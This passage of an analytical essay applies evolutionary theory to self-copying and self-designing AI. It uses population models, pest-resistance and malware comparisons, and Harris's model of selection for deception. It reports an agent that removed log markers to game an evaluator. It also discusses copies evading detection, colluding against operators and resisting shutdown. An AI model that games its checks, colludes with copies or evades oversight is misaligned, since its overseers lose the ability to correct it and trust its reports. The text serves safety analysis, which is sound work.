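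New hidden variants can also arise during the decline. If each copy has one opportunity per round to produce one, a population that starts with N copies and shrinks to a fraction w of its size each round has N/(1 − w) opportunities in total. For 10,000 copies, that is 50,000 opportunities if w is 0.8 and 12,500 if w is 0.2. If one opportunity in 100,000 produces a hidden variant like the one above, the chance that new variants rescue the population is about 12 per cent in the slow decline and 3 per cent in the fast one. A fast decline doesn't help against hidden copies that were there from the start.

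*Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria* applies similar reasoning to genetic "kill switches", which engineers build into bacteria to kill them outside their intended surroundings. Escape depends on how often mutations disable the switch and how many bacteria there are. If a single gene controls the switch, some bacteria in a population large enough for use in the field will almost certainly escape.

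Combining several drugs makes escape rarer. If one bacterium in a million resists drug A and, independently, one in a million resists drug B, a billion bacteria will include about a thousand that resist A, but the chance that any resists both is only one in a thousand. *Coexist or eliminate?* makes the same argument for mixtures of antibodies, which bacteria could escape only through several simultaneous mutations. The benefit disappears if one mutation defeats both drugs. Most of it also disappears if doctors use the drugs one after the other, because the bacteria can then become resistant to one drug at a time. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* describes an exception, in which doctors choose the order so that resistance to one drug makes the bacteria more vulnerable to the next.

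Two inspections that each miss 10 per cent of unauthorised programs will together miss 1 per cent if they fail independently, but still 10 per cent if both rely on the same sign.

Control also works better when it targets something that the replicator can't lose without serious harm. The second malaria test in Ethiopia detected an enzyme that the parasite uses to obtain energy, so losing it would harm the parasite far more than losing HRP2. *Coevolutionary dynamics of viruses and their defective interfering particles* describes a proposed HIV treatment meant to create such an "evolutionary trap", in which any mutation that escapes the treatment also weakens the virus. Large AI models may have a comparable weakness for now. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that they need so much computing power and storage that their covert spread would be easy to detect, though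 better hardware and algorithms may change this.

Cotton farmers have tried resistance management on a very large scale. Pink bollworm caterpillars feed inside cotton bolls, where sprays don't reach them. Since 1996, farmers have planted Bt cotton, which is genetically engineered to make insect-killing proteins from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. According to *A Primer for Using Transgenic Insecticidal Cotton in Developing Countries*, Bt cotton kills nearly all susceptible pink bollworms, and resistance is recessive, so a caterpillar survives only if it inherits the resistance gene from both parents.

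This explains the value of a high dose. If one in a thousand copies of the gene is the resistant version, about one caterpillar in a million inherits it from both parents and about one in 500 from only one parent. A dose too weak to kill caterpillars with one resistant copy would leave about 2,000 times as many survivors as a high dose. American regulators also made farmers plant some ordinary cotton nearby as a refuge for susceptible insects. Moths from the refuge mate with the rare resistant survivors, and their offspring, which have only one resistant copy, die on Bt cotton.

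*Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* (Fabrick, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares results in three countries. In Arizona, most farmers planted the required refuges from 1996 to 2005, and pink bollworms stayed susceptible to Bt cotton. A programme that combined Bt cotton with mass releases of sterile moths then eradicated the pest from the cotton-growing areas of the continental United States, and the government declared the eradication in 2018.

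Farmers in India widely ignored a rule requiring at least 20 per cent of their cotton to be ordinary. In 2008 researchers found insects in the state of Gujarat that tolerated 42 to 47 times the normal lethal dose of the protein in the first Bt cotton. Seed companies had introduced cotton with two proteins in 2006, but insects that already resisted one only had to overcome the other. Resistance to both was widespread by 2015.

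In China resistance began to rise, then fell after farmers started planting a hybrid seed that produces about 25 per cent ordinary plants. They chose it for its lower price and its yield, and slowed the evolution of resistance by accident.

The three countries differ in many ways, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. But resistance involved the same genes in Indian fields as in laboratory strains from the United States and China. Fabrick and colleagues infer that the American and Chinese insects could have evolved resistance in the field too, and that management prevented it.

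Refuges wouldn't work against self-copying programs, because refuges depend on susceptible insects mating with resistant ones, and these programs reproduce without mating. Tolerating some unauthorised copies would only leave more of them. The high-dose principle does carry over, so control should be strong enough that small steps towards escape bring no benefit.

The eradication of smallpox shows that people can eliminate a replicator without reaching every host. If one case infects five others in a population without immunity, it will infect fewer than one once more than 80 per cent of people are immune. Nearly every patient developed a recognisable rash, so health workers could find cases and vaccinate the people around them. The virus had no animal host from which it could return. The campaign also eliminated a much milder form of smallpox, which caused the last naturally acquired case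 in 1977.

In his Quillette essay, Boudry notes that smallpox is the only infectious disease people have eradicated. Rinderpest, a cattle disease declared eradicated in 2011, is a second if animal diseases count. Many other diseases survive because infected people show no symptoms or because animals carry them. An AI system that could run on machines nobody inspects would have a similar refuge.

### Computer viruses and worms as a precedent

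Computer viruses and worms, programs that spread from machine to machine, have circulated since the 1980s. A reader commenting on Boudry's blog calls them a decades-long natural experiment. They have survived defenders' efforts to eliminate them without bringing down the internet.

The Slammer worm of January 2003 doubled the number of infected machines about every 8.5 seconds at first and reached most of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Nobody could respond in that time, so only defences already in place, such as a software update that had been available for six months, could prevent infection. Cadotte cites models of computer viruses in which containment depends on how quickly people act compared with the rate of new infections.

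Conficker, which appeared in late 2008, lasted much longer. It infected millions of machines, and a coalition of companies and researchers formed to fight it. Its creators responded by releasing several new versions within months. The coalition stopped them from making much use of the infected machines, but the worm was still on hundreds of thousands of computers years later.

Malware survives when defenders miss it, as the removal model predicts. But people supply most of the variation, so Boudry and Friederich treat computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection. For example, programmers who studied the defences wrote Conficker's new versions. Some viruses alter their own code as they spread, but only because programmers designed them to. Malware authors also have their own goals. Many want money, which they can't collect if they destroy the machines and networks they exploit.

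The record of malware therefore suggests that people would probably not eradicate self-copying AI once it was widespread, but that continual, imperfect defence could still limit the damage for a long time. The record is a much weaker guide to programs that can redesign themselves, because malware has mostly changed only when a person wrote a new version.

In the removal model, that delay means that redesigning the program slightly faster can turn decline into growth. Let b be 1.6 again, and suppose that defenders need four rounds to learn to recognise a new version. During those rounds each copy leaves 1.152 copies. After that it leaves 0.64, because people now remove half the copies and hiding still slows the program's spread. The population shrinks by 28 per cent per cycle if a new version replaces the old one everywhere every six rounds, but grows by 13 per cent per cycle if this happens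 every five.

Defenders can also get faster. If they recognised each version after three rounds instead of four, the population would shrink by 37 per cent over a five-round cycle. Boudry expects docile AI systems to help hunt down feral ones, which could bring about this improvement. We can't tell from forty years of malware which side would gain more from AI, because people did the work on both sides for most of that time. But if b were 1.2, even a version that defenders couldn't yet recognise would leave only 0.864 copies per round. Faster redesign would then help only if it also made hiding take less effort or copying easier.

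### The measures proposed in 2026

The abstract of *Evolvable AI*, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, recommends controlling replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception and loss of control become disadvantages. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* adds details, including licences, staged releases, audits and ways for people to override a system.

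Controlling replication would mean requiring human approval before anyone deployed an AI system or the system started running on its own servers. In the removal model, this lowers b and reduces the number of copies that escape from authorised use. The rule has to bind whoever supplies the compute, because a copy already running without permission won't seek approval. If most cloud companies refused unapproved copies but a few accepted them, b would depend largely on how much capacity those few had.

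Treating variants as genetic material would mean recording where each one came from and reviewing changes before anyone passed them on. These changes include adapters, which are small add-ons that alter a model's behaviour, and merges, which combine several models into one. Rana and Singh also want developers to record the origins of prompts and stored memories.

Records would let people act against a whole lineage after finding one bad copy. Suppose a lineage has 20 hidden copies and people have a 10 per cent chance of finding each one in each search. If they remove only what they find, they remove two copies per search on average. But they have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one, and with complete records they could then trace and remove all 20. Unauthorised copies are the least likely to appear in the records, so this would work best against systems that had not yet escaped.

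Developers would routinely test for deception and hold back systems that fail, so that deception becomes a disadvantage. This measure is the most vulnerable to its proposers' own argument, because tests favour the deceptive systems they miss unless developers have sound versions to choose instead, as in the earlier example. Several independent tests could also make the drawbacks of deception outweigh its benefits, as with hiding in the removal model.

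### The dispute over precaution

Müller and colleagues defend immediate action by appealing to the precautionary principle. They cite the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, which holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They argue that the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society.

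A rule of acting on the worst outcome goes well beyond the Rio Declaration, which covers only cost-effective measures and so allows costs to be weighed. Under such a rule, the response would be the same whether the chance of collapse was one in ten or one in a million. The rule could justify almost any restriction as long as some experts thought AI might end civilisation.

Boudry objects that the precautionary principle counts the risks of a new technology but not the harm of going without it. He argues that resistance to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, and that the ban on Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, led to blindness and stunted growth. He accepts that a narrower rule may be justified when the danger is catastrophic and irreversible, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed. If the most worried experts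 are right, he says, no benefit from AI would justify the risk.

Boudry's remaining objection is that knowing how to build AI doesn't tell someone what it takes for a system to have goals or interests, which he considers a matter for biologists and psychologists. This objection has less force against Müller and Szathmáry, who are evolutionary biologists. However, their own appeal to expert agreement is not strong. They point out that Hendrycks shares their intuition, but they also draw on his paper, so the two opinions aren't independent.

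Boudry's examples also differ from self-copying AI because a government can close a nuclear plant, whereas a replicator may keep spreading after everyone regrets releasing it. *Understanding and translating evolutionary adaptations in animals exposed to contaminated diets* raises the concern that people may be unable to take back engineered live organisms. *Microbial Primer* raises a similar concern about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules of life, which immune systems might fail to recognise. It concludes that neither containment nor countermeasures could currently make the risk of creating them acceptable.

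The two sides also disagree about how much people can foresee. *Evolvable AI* asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", and Boudry replied that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues answer that they meant that all the conceivable routes by which a new animal disease could reach people were known before the pandemic, and that stricter regulation could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped them all, and expects feral AI to be just as hard to predict. If he is right, that favours measures that don't depend on prediction, such as limits on access to compute, which would slow many kinds of self-copying system.

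Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the practical disagreement is narrower than the argument over principles suggests. The case for an early ban also holds without basing the decision on the worst outcome. If one copy in 10,000 is hidden, a population of 100 has about a 1 per cent chance of containing a hidden copy, and people who removed the easily found copies would probably have removed them all. A population of a million would contain about a hundred hidden copies, and with b at 1.6, at least one of their lineages would almost certainly survive.

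## How inheritance and variation in AI differ from those in organisms

The removal model treated hiding like a gene. Every copy of a hidden program was hidden too, and new hidden variants appeared at a low, fixed rate. AI systems inherit and vary in messier ways. People copy the parts of a system separately, designers choose most of the changes, systems can pass on what they have learned, and unrelated systems can use the same code. These differences can make AI systems evolve much faster than organisms, but several of them also reduce the role of selection.

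### The unit of selection in AI

A working AI agent consists of several things that people can copy without copying the rest. Rana and Singh list prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code and policies among the things that could persist and be inherited. Five units cover most cases:

| Unit | How variants arise | What happens when people replace the underlying model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | training, merging | the old weights go out of use |
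| Fine-tuned variant or adapter | further training for a particular purpose | usually needs training again |
| Agent program | rewriting by engineers or by other agents | continues with small changes |
| Prompt | rewriting | continues, but may work differently |
| Stored memory | the agent's own experience | continues if the new model can read it |

Suppose a company moves all its agents to a new model but keeps their prompts and memories. The old lineage has died out at that company if we trace lineages by weights, but every lineage has survived if we trace them by prompts. If the old agents evaded monitoring because of something in their weights, the new model may not have the problem. But if they did so because of a note that one agent saved in a shared memory, the problem may persist, because the new model will read the note too.

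Researchers tracking selection should therefore count whichever unit contains the difference they are studying, such as the weights or the prompt. In the simulated market where short prompts displaced long ones, all the agents ran on the same weights, so selection could act only on the prompts.

A provider may run a million identical copies of one set of weights. As with a computer virus whose copies are all identical, selection can't change such a population. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives this from the Price equation, as a version of a theorem that the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. If copying is exact, then from one round to the next:

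change in average fitness = variance of fitness/average fitness

If half the copies leave 1 copy each and the other half leave 1.2, the average is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01, so average fitness rises by about 0.009. The variance shrinks as the fitter kind takes over, and once every copy is the fitter kind, no variance is left and average fitness stops rising. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) likewise notes that selection alone makes a population more uniform, and that a single large model has no natural source of heritable variation.

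People create a lot of variation in AI models by modifying published ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Models from the same family had more traits in common than unrelated models did, so models do inherit traits. Traits also changed in consistent directions. Descendants tended to have more permissive licences than their ancestors, to support only English instead of many languages, and to come with shorter documentation.

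These trends, like an industry-wide decline in safety, aren't by themselves evidence of selection, because most people who modify a multilingual model may only want it for English. A test for selection would have to check whether English-only models had more descendants than the others.

### Drexler's argument

Boudry's claim that a deployed model has nothing at stake draws on Drexler's (2025) argument in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* about what machine learning selects. Drexler notes that an animal exists only because each of its ancestors survived long enough to reproduce. Every trait it inherited has passed through that filter, so self-preservation comes before everything else. In machine learning, training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors on certain tasks, researchers keep the architectures that learn well, and developers keep the training procedures and data that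 produce useful models. A system's own persistence does not count as success at any of these levels.

An animal that dies before reproducing passes on no genes, but when a partly trained model performs badly, the training algorithm uses the model's errors to calculate which way to adjust the parameters.

Drexler adds that there is often no single system whose survival could matter. One product may call on dozens of models, each for a brief task. Many instances of a system can also share updates based on their combined experience, which he calls fleet learning. Knowledge and habits then persist whether or not any particular instance does.

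He concludes that AI systems don't develop a drive to preserve themselves by default, and he likens their development to the breeding of dogs and cattle. He still sees a risk, because he expects selection to favour systems that please people, which could be catastrophic for people's judgement and independence. In a note, he also grants that self-preserving behaviour could come from reinforcement learning, from imitating people, from designs that maintain goals over time, or from economic pressure on AI systems and the companies that run them. He thinks people can reduce these risks through training, design and regulation, because they depend on particular conditions.

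*Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) describes training as a kind of selection among the many patterns of weights in a large network, strengthening those that reduce error and weakening the rest. But training doesn't copy these patterns, so they aren't replicators. Even if they were, the successful ones would be those that reduced error, which is Drexler's point.

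Drexler's argument is convincing about training but less so about what happens afterwards, because selection does not require individuals that persist. A bacterium ceases to exist as an individual each time it divides, yet bacteria evolve very well. A fleet of AI instances that share every update is a lineage with unusually good inheritance. Whether selection favours its persistence depends on whether some heritable feature affects how many instances people keep running. If customers find one version hard to replace, that version will last even though no training objective rewarded persistence. Drexler's concession about economic pressure covers this case. His argument therefore shows that developers now select mainly for usefulness, but it leaves open what competition between deployed systems would select for.

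### Designed changes

Genetic mutations don't arise because an organism needs them, and most are harmful or make no difference. Engineers change AI systems deliberately, and AI systems increasingly do the same to other AI systems.

Design has the greatest speed advantage over natural selection when an improvement requires several changes that are useless or harmful separately. If three mutations each occur independently in one bacterium in a million, only one in a billion billion will have all three. Selection can't build the combination gradually, because bacteria with only one or two of the mutations do no better than the rest. A programmer who understands the problem can make three such changes to a program in an afternoon. Because a designer can skip the small steps towards escape, the high-dose principle from resistance management is weaker for AI.

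Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, tried to measure the advantage of design by collecting 935 published experiments in which researchers removed or altered one part of an AI model. Of the 568 that removed a whole component, 68 per cent made the model worse and 13 per cent made it better. In the organisms used for comparison, 1 to 6 per cent of mutations were beneficial. Spiro attributes the difference to engineers testing changes they expect to help.

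However, researchers often remove a component from a model they have already improved, to show that the model needs it. The result also depends on who gathered the data. Of the 795 experiments that a language model extracted, 15.3 per cent showed an improvement, but none of the 140 that Spiro collected by hand did. The 13 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how much design speeds up evolution.

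Spiro also lists 14 features of AI models that separate research groups invented three to five times each. If evasion arose repeatedly in this way, tracing the descendants of one evasive system would miss systems in which it arose separately.

Design speeds up change, but it also weakens the analogy with natural selection. When a designer foresees what will work, that foresight explains much of the result and selection explains less. Boudry and Friederich therefore regard evolution as less Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent agents. This is reassuring only if the designers want what people want, because an AI system that designed its successors to avoid detection would also be directing evolution intelligently.

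### Inheriting what was learned

An AI system can inherit what its predecessor learned through practice, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the strong arms their parent developed at the forge. Developers can train a new model on an old one's successful work, and an agent can pass its notes to a replacement. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals passed on traits they had acquired during their lives.

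Lo and Zhao (2026) calculate how much faster this could be in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. In their model, individuals choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds in any generation. Those that choose the other leave no offspring. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members taking each action equals that action's chance of success.

In their example, the first action's chance of success rises permanently from 40 to 60 per cent. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already takes it 60 per cent of the time, while the rest still take it 40 per cent of the time. Lo and Zhao then count the generations needed to eliminate 99 per cent of the resulting loss in growth:

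- With selection alone, the population has to wait for the rare lineage to take over, which needs about 145 generations.
- If the others also learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and passing on the improvement, about 22 generations are enough.
- If they also generate one new variant of themselves per generation, which closes a random share of the gap of up to a half before they learn, it takes 6.2 generations. If they generate ten variants and keep the best, it takes 3.9.

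With these numbers, learning in this model is faster than selection in the long run only if it closes more than about 7.8 per cent of the gap in each generation. When it does, selection loses most of its influence, because the others come to resemble the rare lineage as they learn, leaving it with hardly any advantage. Learned inheritance therefore speeds up adaptation and also weakens the analogy with natural selection.

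It also makes the population depend on whoever decides what counts as an improvement. If an evaluator mistakenly rewards taking the first action 55 per cent of the time, the learners will settle at 55 per cent, and generating more variants only gets them there sooner. The lineage that takes the action 60 per cent of the time still grows faster, but by only about 0.5 per cent per generation. Starting from one in 10,000, it would need roughly 1,800 generations to reach half the population, compared with about 114 if the others had learned nothing and stayed at 40 per cent. Selection corrects the error slowly because the error reduces growth so little, but the error might still matter a great deal to people.

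A real system has exploited an evaluator's mistake in a cruder way. Lo and Zhao report that the experimenters running the Darwin Gödel Machine wanted agents to stop falsely claiming to have used tools, and detected the false claims through special markers in the agents' logs. One descendant removed the markers and got a perfect score.

AI systems also inherit from people. *Instrumental succession* compares pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast body of human writing, to Lamarckian inheritance, because the ways of speaking that people use most become part of the model's structure. Boudry says a model can reproduce deception from human writing, and Drexler says the same of self-preservation. An AI system might therefore resist being switched off even if none of its ancestors survived by resisting.

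### Borrowing between unrelated systems

Drexler notes that AI developers can read about another team's invention and use it at once. Bats, by contrast, can never acquire the feathered wings that birds evolved. Bacteria are closer to AI in this respect, since they can take up resistance genes from quite different lineages. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a suggestion by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that a language model could do something similar by predicting which abilities it needs to survive, then finding and incorporating the code for them.

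Borrowing can defeat a defence that relies on combinations of traits being rare. The earlier calculation for two drugs assumed that bacteria couldn't exchange genes. If they can, a single transfer from a bacterium that resists one drug to one that resists the other is enough to produce resistance to both. Two programs that had each learned to evade a different inspection could pool their methods in the same way.

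Borrowing also lets a trait spread widely while the lineage that invented it grows little. Take the variant that skips a check and does 5 per cent more work. If every rival copies the shortcut after ten rounds, all the systems will have it, but the variant's share of compute will have grown only from 1 per cent to 1.6 and will then stop growing. In such cases it is better to treat the piece of code as the unit of selection than the system that contains it.

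Borrowing speeds up the spread of useful traits and weakens selection between whole systems. It can spread a good safety tool as quickly as a bad shortcut. Few developers would knowingly borrow a method of evading their own control, but they might adopt a useful package that happened to contain one. AI agents that choose their own tools might be less careful.

### Harris's model of AI systems that design their successors

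Fisher's theorem no longer holds when successors differ greatly from their parents. Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, built his model for that case. It begins with a single program and has three main features:

- Each program proposes successors with fixed probabilities. These follow from its code, and people can't alter them.
- People decide how much compute to give each program's successors. This amount is the program's fitness.
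- Descent forms a tree. Each program has one parent, branches never rejoin, and no program ever reappears.

A successor's compute equals its parent's compute multiplied by the parent's fitness and by the probability that the parent proposes that successor. If a program has 10 units of compute and a fitness of 2, and proposes successor B with 70 per cent probability and successor C with 30 per cent, the next round will have 14 units of compute running B and 6 running C.

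Immediate fitness can be a poor guide to long-run success. Suppose program X has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program Y and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. If each starts with one unit, X's line leads by 3 units to 2 after one round, but trails by 3 to 4 after two rounds and by 3 to 1,024 after ten. Harris measures a program's prospects by its *lineage exponent*, the long-run average factor by which its line grows per round. Here it is 1 for X and 2 for Y. If one line's exponent exceeds that of all the others together, that line takes over.

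Average fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. If each program proposes only one successor, and each successor is slightly worse than its parent, fitness falls for ever, because the people who control the compute have nothing better to give it to. Giving every program some minimum chance of a successor at least as fit as itself guarantees a lower bound on the long-run growth rate, but average fitness still might not settle. If the minimum chance is 10 per cent and the highest reachable fitness is 2, the lower bound is 0.2.

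Harris therefore adds a stronger condition, which he calls *η-locking*. Every program must have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only further copies like itself. He proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest value that any line of descent can reach or approach, and almost all programs end up with fitness close to that value.

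For example, if the highest reachable fitness is 2 and η is 10 per cent, a locked line with a fitness of 1.95 grows by a factor of 1.95 per round. The group made up of everything except locked lines with a fitness above 1.9 grows by a factor of at most 1.9. Programs in the group with a fitness of 1.9 or less cannot grow faster than that. Fitter programs in the group are all unlocked, and at least a tenth of their successors are locked copies, which leave the group, so the successors that remain grow by a factor of at most 0.9 × 2, or 1.8. If the locked line starts with 1 per cent of the compute and the group has the rest, locked lines with a fitness above 1.9 will have more than half within 177 rounds. The same reasoning works for any threshold closer to 2.

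The proof fails if fitness has no upper limit. A new program may be so much fitter than all earlier ones that its successors far outnumber the old locked lines, even though most of those successors are useless. Average fitness can then rise without limit while a large share of programs keep failing.

A program can be very fit without being good for people. Harris proves that expected usefulness converges to whatever is typical of the fittest programs if usefulness is bounded and varies smoothly with fitness. If a single rare program could cause unlimited harm, the convergence of fitness does not guarantee anything about expected usefulness.

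### What happens when deception pays

To study deception, Harris splits a program's fitness into a part it earns through real capability and a part it earns by misleading its evaluators. He proves that under η-locking, if fitness is bounded, the average of each part converges to its highest reachable value.

Suppose capability can add up to 6 units to a program's fitness and deception up to 2. An honest program of the highest capability has a fitness of 6, while an equally capable and fully deceptive one has 8. If both make faithful copies and the deceptive one starts with 1 per cent of their combined compute, it will have more than half by round 16. A program can have the maximum of both traits, so selection for deception doesn't reduce capability here.

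This depends on Harris's explicit assumptions that capability and deception are independent and that their contributions to fitness add up. Independence means that a deceptive program is no better or worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. Suppose instead that each unit of fitness gained through deception reduces the fitness gained through capability by 2 units. The fittest program is then entirely honest, with a fitness of 6. If the reduction is only half a unit, the fittest program is fully deceptive, with a fitness of 7, but capability contributes 5 instead of 6. The theorem also assumes that deception increases fitness on average. If evaluators catch it often enough to make its average contribution negative, selection removes it, as Boudry expects.

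The model also leaves out merging, although developers do merge AI models. A merged program has two parents, so descent no longer forms a tree and the proofs don't apply. Merging could combine capability and deception sooner if they arose in separate lines, but it could also spread a defence.

Harris's theorem also assumes that programs and people don't respond to one another. In its model, people can't inspect more when deception becomes common, and programs can't form alliances or change their designs after seeing how people behave. The theorem therefore can't show whether increasing inspection as deception spreads, as in the earlier example, would limit deception.

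η-locking is easy to imagine for software, since a program can propose an exact copy of itself and people can keep old versions. But the locked copies must also keep their fitness for ever. In practice, a model that is useful this year may get no compute next year because the work has changed.

Harris tentatively suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators, but he grants that systems could still exploit the tests. His concession is significant because exploiting a test can count as deception under a functional definition, which doesn't require a human victim. The Avida organisms that stopped copying themselves during Ofria's test deceived a fully automatic evaluator, and so did the agent that removed the markers from its logs. Objective tests help when they measure the right thing in the conditions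 that matter, as Ofria's final method did.

### Kinship among copies

Harris suggests that later models could include kinship, which biologists use to explain why animals help one another. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection can favour helping a relative if the relative's gain, multiplied by their relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the gain must be more than twice the loss. Genetically identical individuals have a relatedness of 1, so any gain greater than the loss is enough. Some aphids, which live in colonies of clones, produce soldiers that defend the colony and never reproduce.

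Identical copies of an AI system would have no genetic conflict. It makes no difference to the lineage which copy survives, so a copy might let operators delete it if this kept them from finding ten others. Copies disposed to do this could cooperate against people more reliably than human conspirators, who can each gain by betraying the rest.

Being identical, however, doesn't make AI systems inclined to help their copies. If every system in a population is the same, there are no differences for selection to act on, so it can't favour helping. A tendency to help copies could spread through selection only if systems that had it competed with systems that lacked it. The tendency could also come from training or reasoning, without any selection between lineages.

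Copies may also be identical in one unit, such as their weights, and different in another, such as their prompts. Two agents with the same weights might have opposite instructions, one to negotiate for a buyer and the other for a seller. The agents in the simulated market similarly shared their weights but competed through their prompts.

Helpers also need to recognise members of their own lineage. Suppose half the agents on a platform belong to lineage A and half to lineage B, and each member of A gives up 1 unit of compute to provide another agent with 3. If A's members help only one another, their lineage gains 2 units each time. If they help at random, A gains only half a unit on average while B gains one and a half, so helping puts A at a disadvantage to B.

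### Could AI systems exclude selfish variants?

A program can easily check whether two files are identical by comparing short fingerprints calculated from them, which will almost certainly differ if the files do. Some critics of Hendrycks's argument go further and suggest that AI systems could read one another's code, identify those that would exploit their partners, and refuse to deal with them. Groups of honest systems would then avoid losses from exploitation and could outgrow groups of selfish ones.

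A selfish animal can get into a cooperative group by pretending to cooperate, or a mutation can make an animal born in the group selfish. The critics think both would be rarer among AI systems, because reading a system's code would expose pretence, and a system that cared about its goals would try to ensure that any successors it designed shared them.

This could work for short programs that state their rules plainly, but large models are much harder to read. Their behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, as well as on prompts and memories that may change after an inspection. Boudry largely accepts Müller and colleagues' point that people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, and adds that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing genetics. AI inspectors would also have to rely on behaviour unless they could understand weights much better than people do.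 A fingerprint can confirm that a system is an exact copy of a trusted one, but it can't show how a new variant will behave.

An inspector also needs to know that the code it has read is the code that is running, because a selfish system could present an honest program and run a different one.

Even accurate inspection may not keep a large group honest. Suppose one applicant in 100 is an exploiter, and inspection keeps out 95 per cent of exploiters and admits all honest applicants. A group of 100 then has about a 5 per cent chance of containing an exploiter. A group of 10,000 will contain about five on average and is almost certain to contain at least one. If exploiters grow 5 per cent faster than their honest partners, those five and their copies will be a majority by round 156. Small groups do better, for the same reason that small droplets protected replicators from parasites. Repeating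 the inspection won't help if the exploiters passed because of a heritable trait that it can't detect, since their copies will pass too.

An AI system that designs its successors could still produce selfish ones. It may try to give them its own goals and fail, as human developers do now.

AI systems that are honest with each other may still deceive people. A group might admit only systems that never betray another member, and might count reporting a member to its human operators as betrayal. Inspection would then make the group better at evading control. To prevent this, people would have to set the conditions of membership and enforce them from outside, for example through the signed and revocable agent variants that Rana and Singh propose. A signature lets an operator confirm that an agent is an approved version, and revoking it can shut every copy of that version out of services that check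 signatures.

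## Who decides which AI systems are copied

An operator who approves some versions of an agent and revokes others is roughly like a dog breeder choosing which puppies to breed from. Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on this comparison. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but see no reason to expect selection by people who plan ahead to produce selfish systems, even in a ruthless market.

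### Darwinian spaces

Lewontin's conditions don't distinguish dogs from wolves, since both populations meet them. To draw finer distinctions, Boudry and Friederich use a framework that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith published in 2009. He places each population in a "Darwinian space" according to how strongly it has certain features. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, lists five, which bacteria in a patient taking an antibiotic can illustrate:

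- *Fidelity of heredity* is how closely offspring resemble their parents. A resistant bacterium nearly always has resistant daughters.
- *Abundance of variation* is how much individuals differ. A billion bacteria include many kinds of mutant.
- *Competition* is how far one individual's success comes at the expense of others. Bacteria that survive the drug get food that the dead ones would have used.
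- *Continuity* is whether small changes in an organism make small changes in its fitness. A slightly better pump for expelling the drug lets a bacterium survive a slightly higher dose.
- *Dependence on intrinsic features* is how far success comes from what individuals are like. It is high if bacteria survive because of their pumps, and low if they survive because the drug happened not to reach them.

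These bacteria score high on every dimension, which makes them a paradigm case of natural selection. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) explains what happens when scores are low. If heredity is poor, improvements disappear as fast as they build up. If continuity is low, no series of small improvements leads to the best design, so the population gets stuck. If success depends mostly on luck, the population merely drifts.

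An animal's cells are a marginal case of natural selection. They vary, divide and pass on their features, so they meet the minimal conditions for it, as *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* explains. But because of where they are in the body, an egg cell may leave descendants in the animal's offspring while a skin cell does not, however well it divides. Godfrey-Smith says that the evolution of many-celled bodies "de-Darwinized" their cells. In cancer, the cells start competing with one another again.

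Boudry and Friederich consider AI a marginal case of natural selection for several reasons, including the borrowing and large planned changes described earlier. They think the most important reason is that intelligent people direct the process, influencing which variants arise and, more importantly, which survive.

Godfrey-Smith's five dimensions do not include a selector's foresight. He called his list "obviously incomplete", so adding foresight is fair, but unlike poor heredity or a large role for luck, it does not make selection weak. The difference between a chihuahua and a wolf shows how much breeders can change an animal. Selection by breeders is marginal only in the sense that it serves the breeders' aims, and it can be just as powerful when those aims are bad or badly thought out.

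### Dogs rather than wolves

Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* by discussing breeders. He distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders set out to change a breed, from unconscious selection, in which people simply keep the animals they like best. He wrote that "Man selects only for his own good", whereas selection in nature preserves what benefits the organism.

Boudry and Friederich therefore think dogs are a better comparison for AI systems than wolves. When nobody chooses which animals breed, an urge to stay alive and gather resources nearly always helps an animal leave descendants. A dog that attacks people, however, is likely to leave fewer, because its owners kill it or don't let it breed. Lewontin's conditions hold for both wolves and dogs, but selection pushes them in opposite directions.

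On this account, AI systems are in the same position as dogs, because people decide which models to train, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by outcompeting other models in the wild. If developers try to remove systems that show signs of deceit or of seeking dominance, those systems will leave fewer successors, other things being equal.

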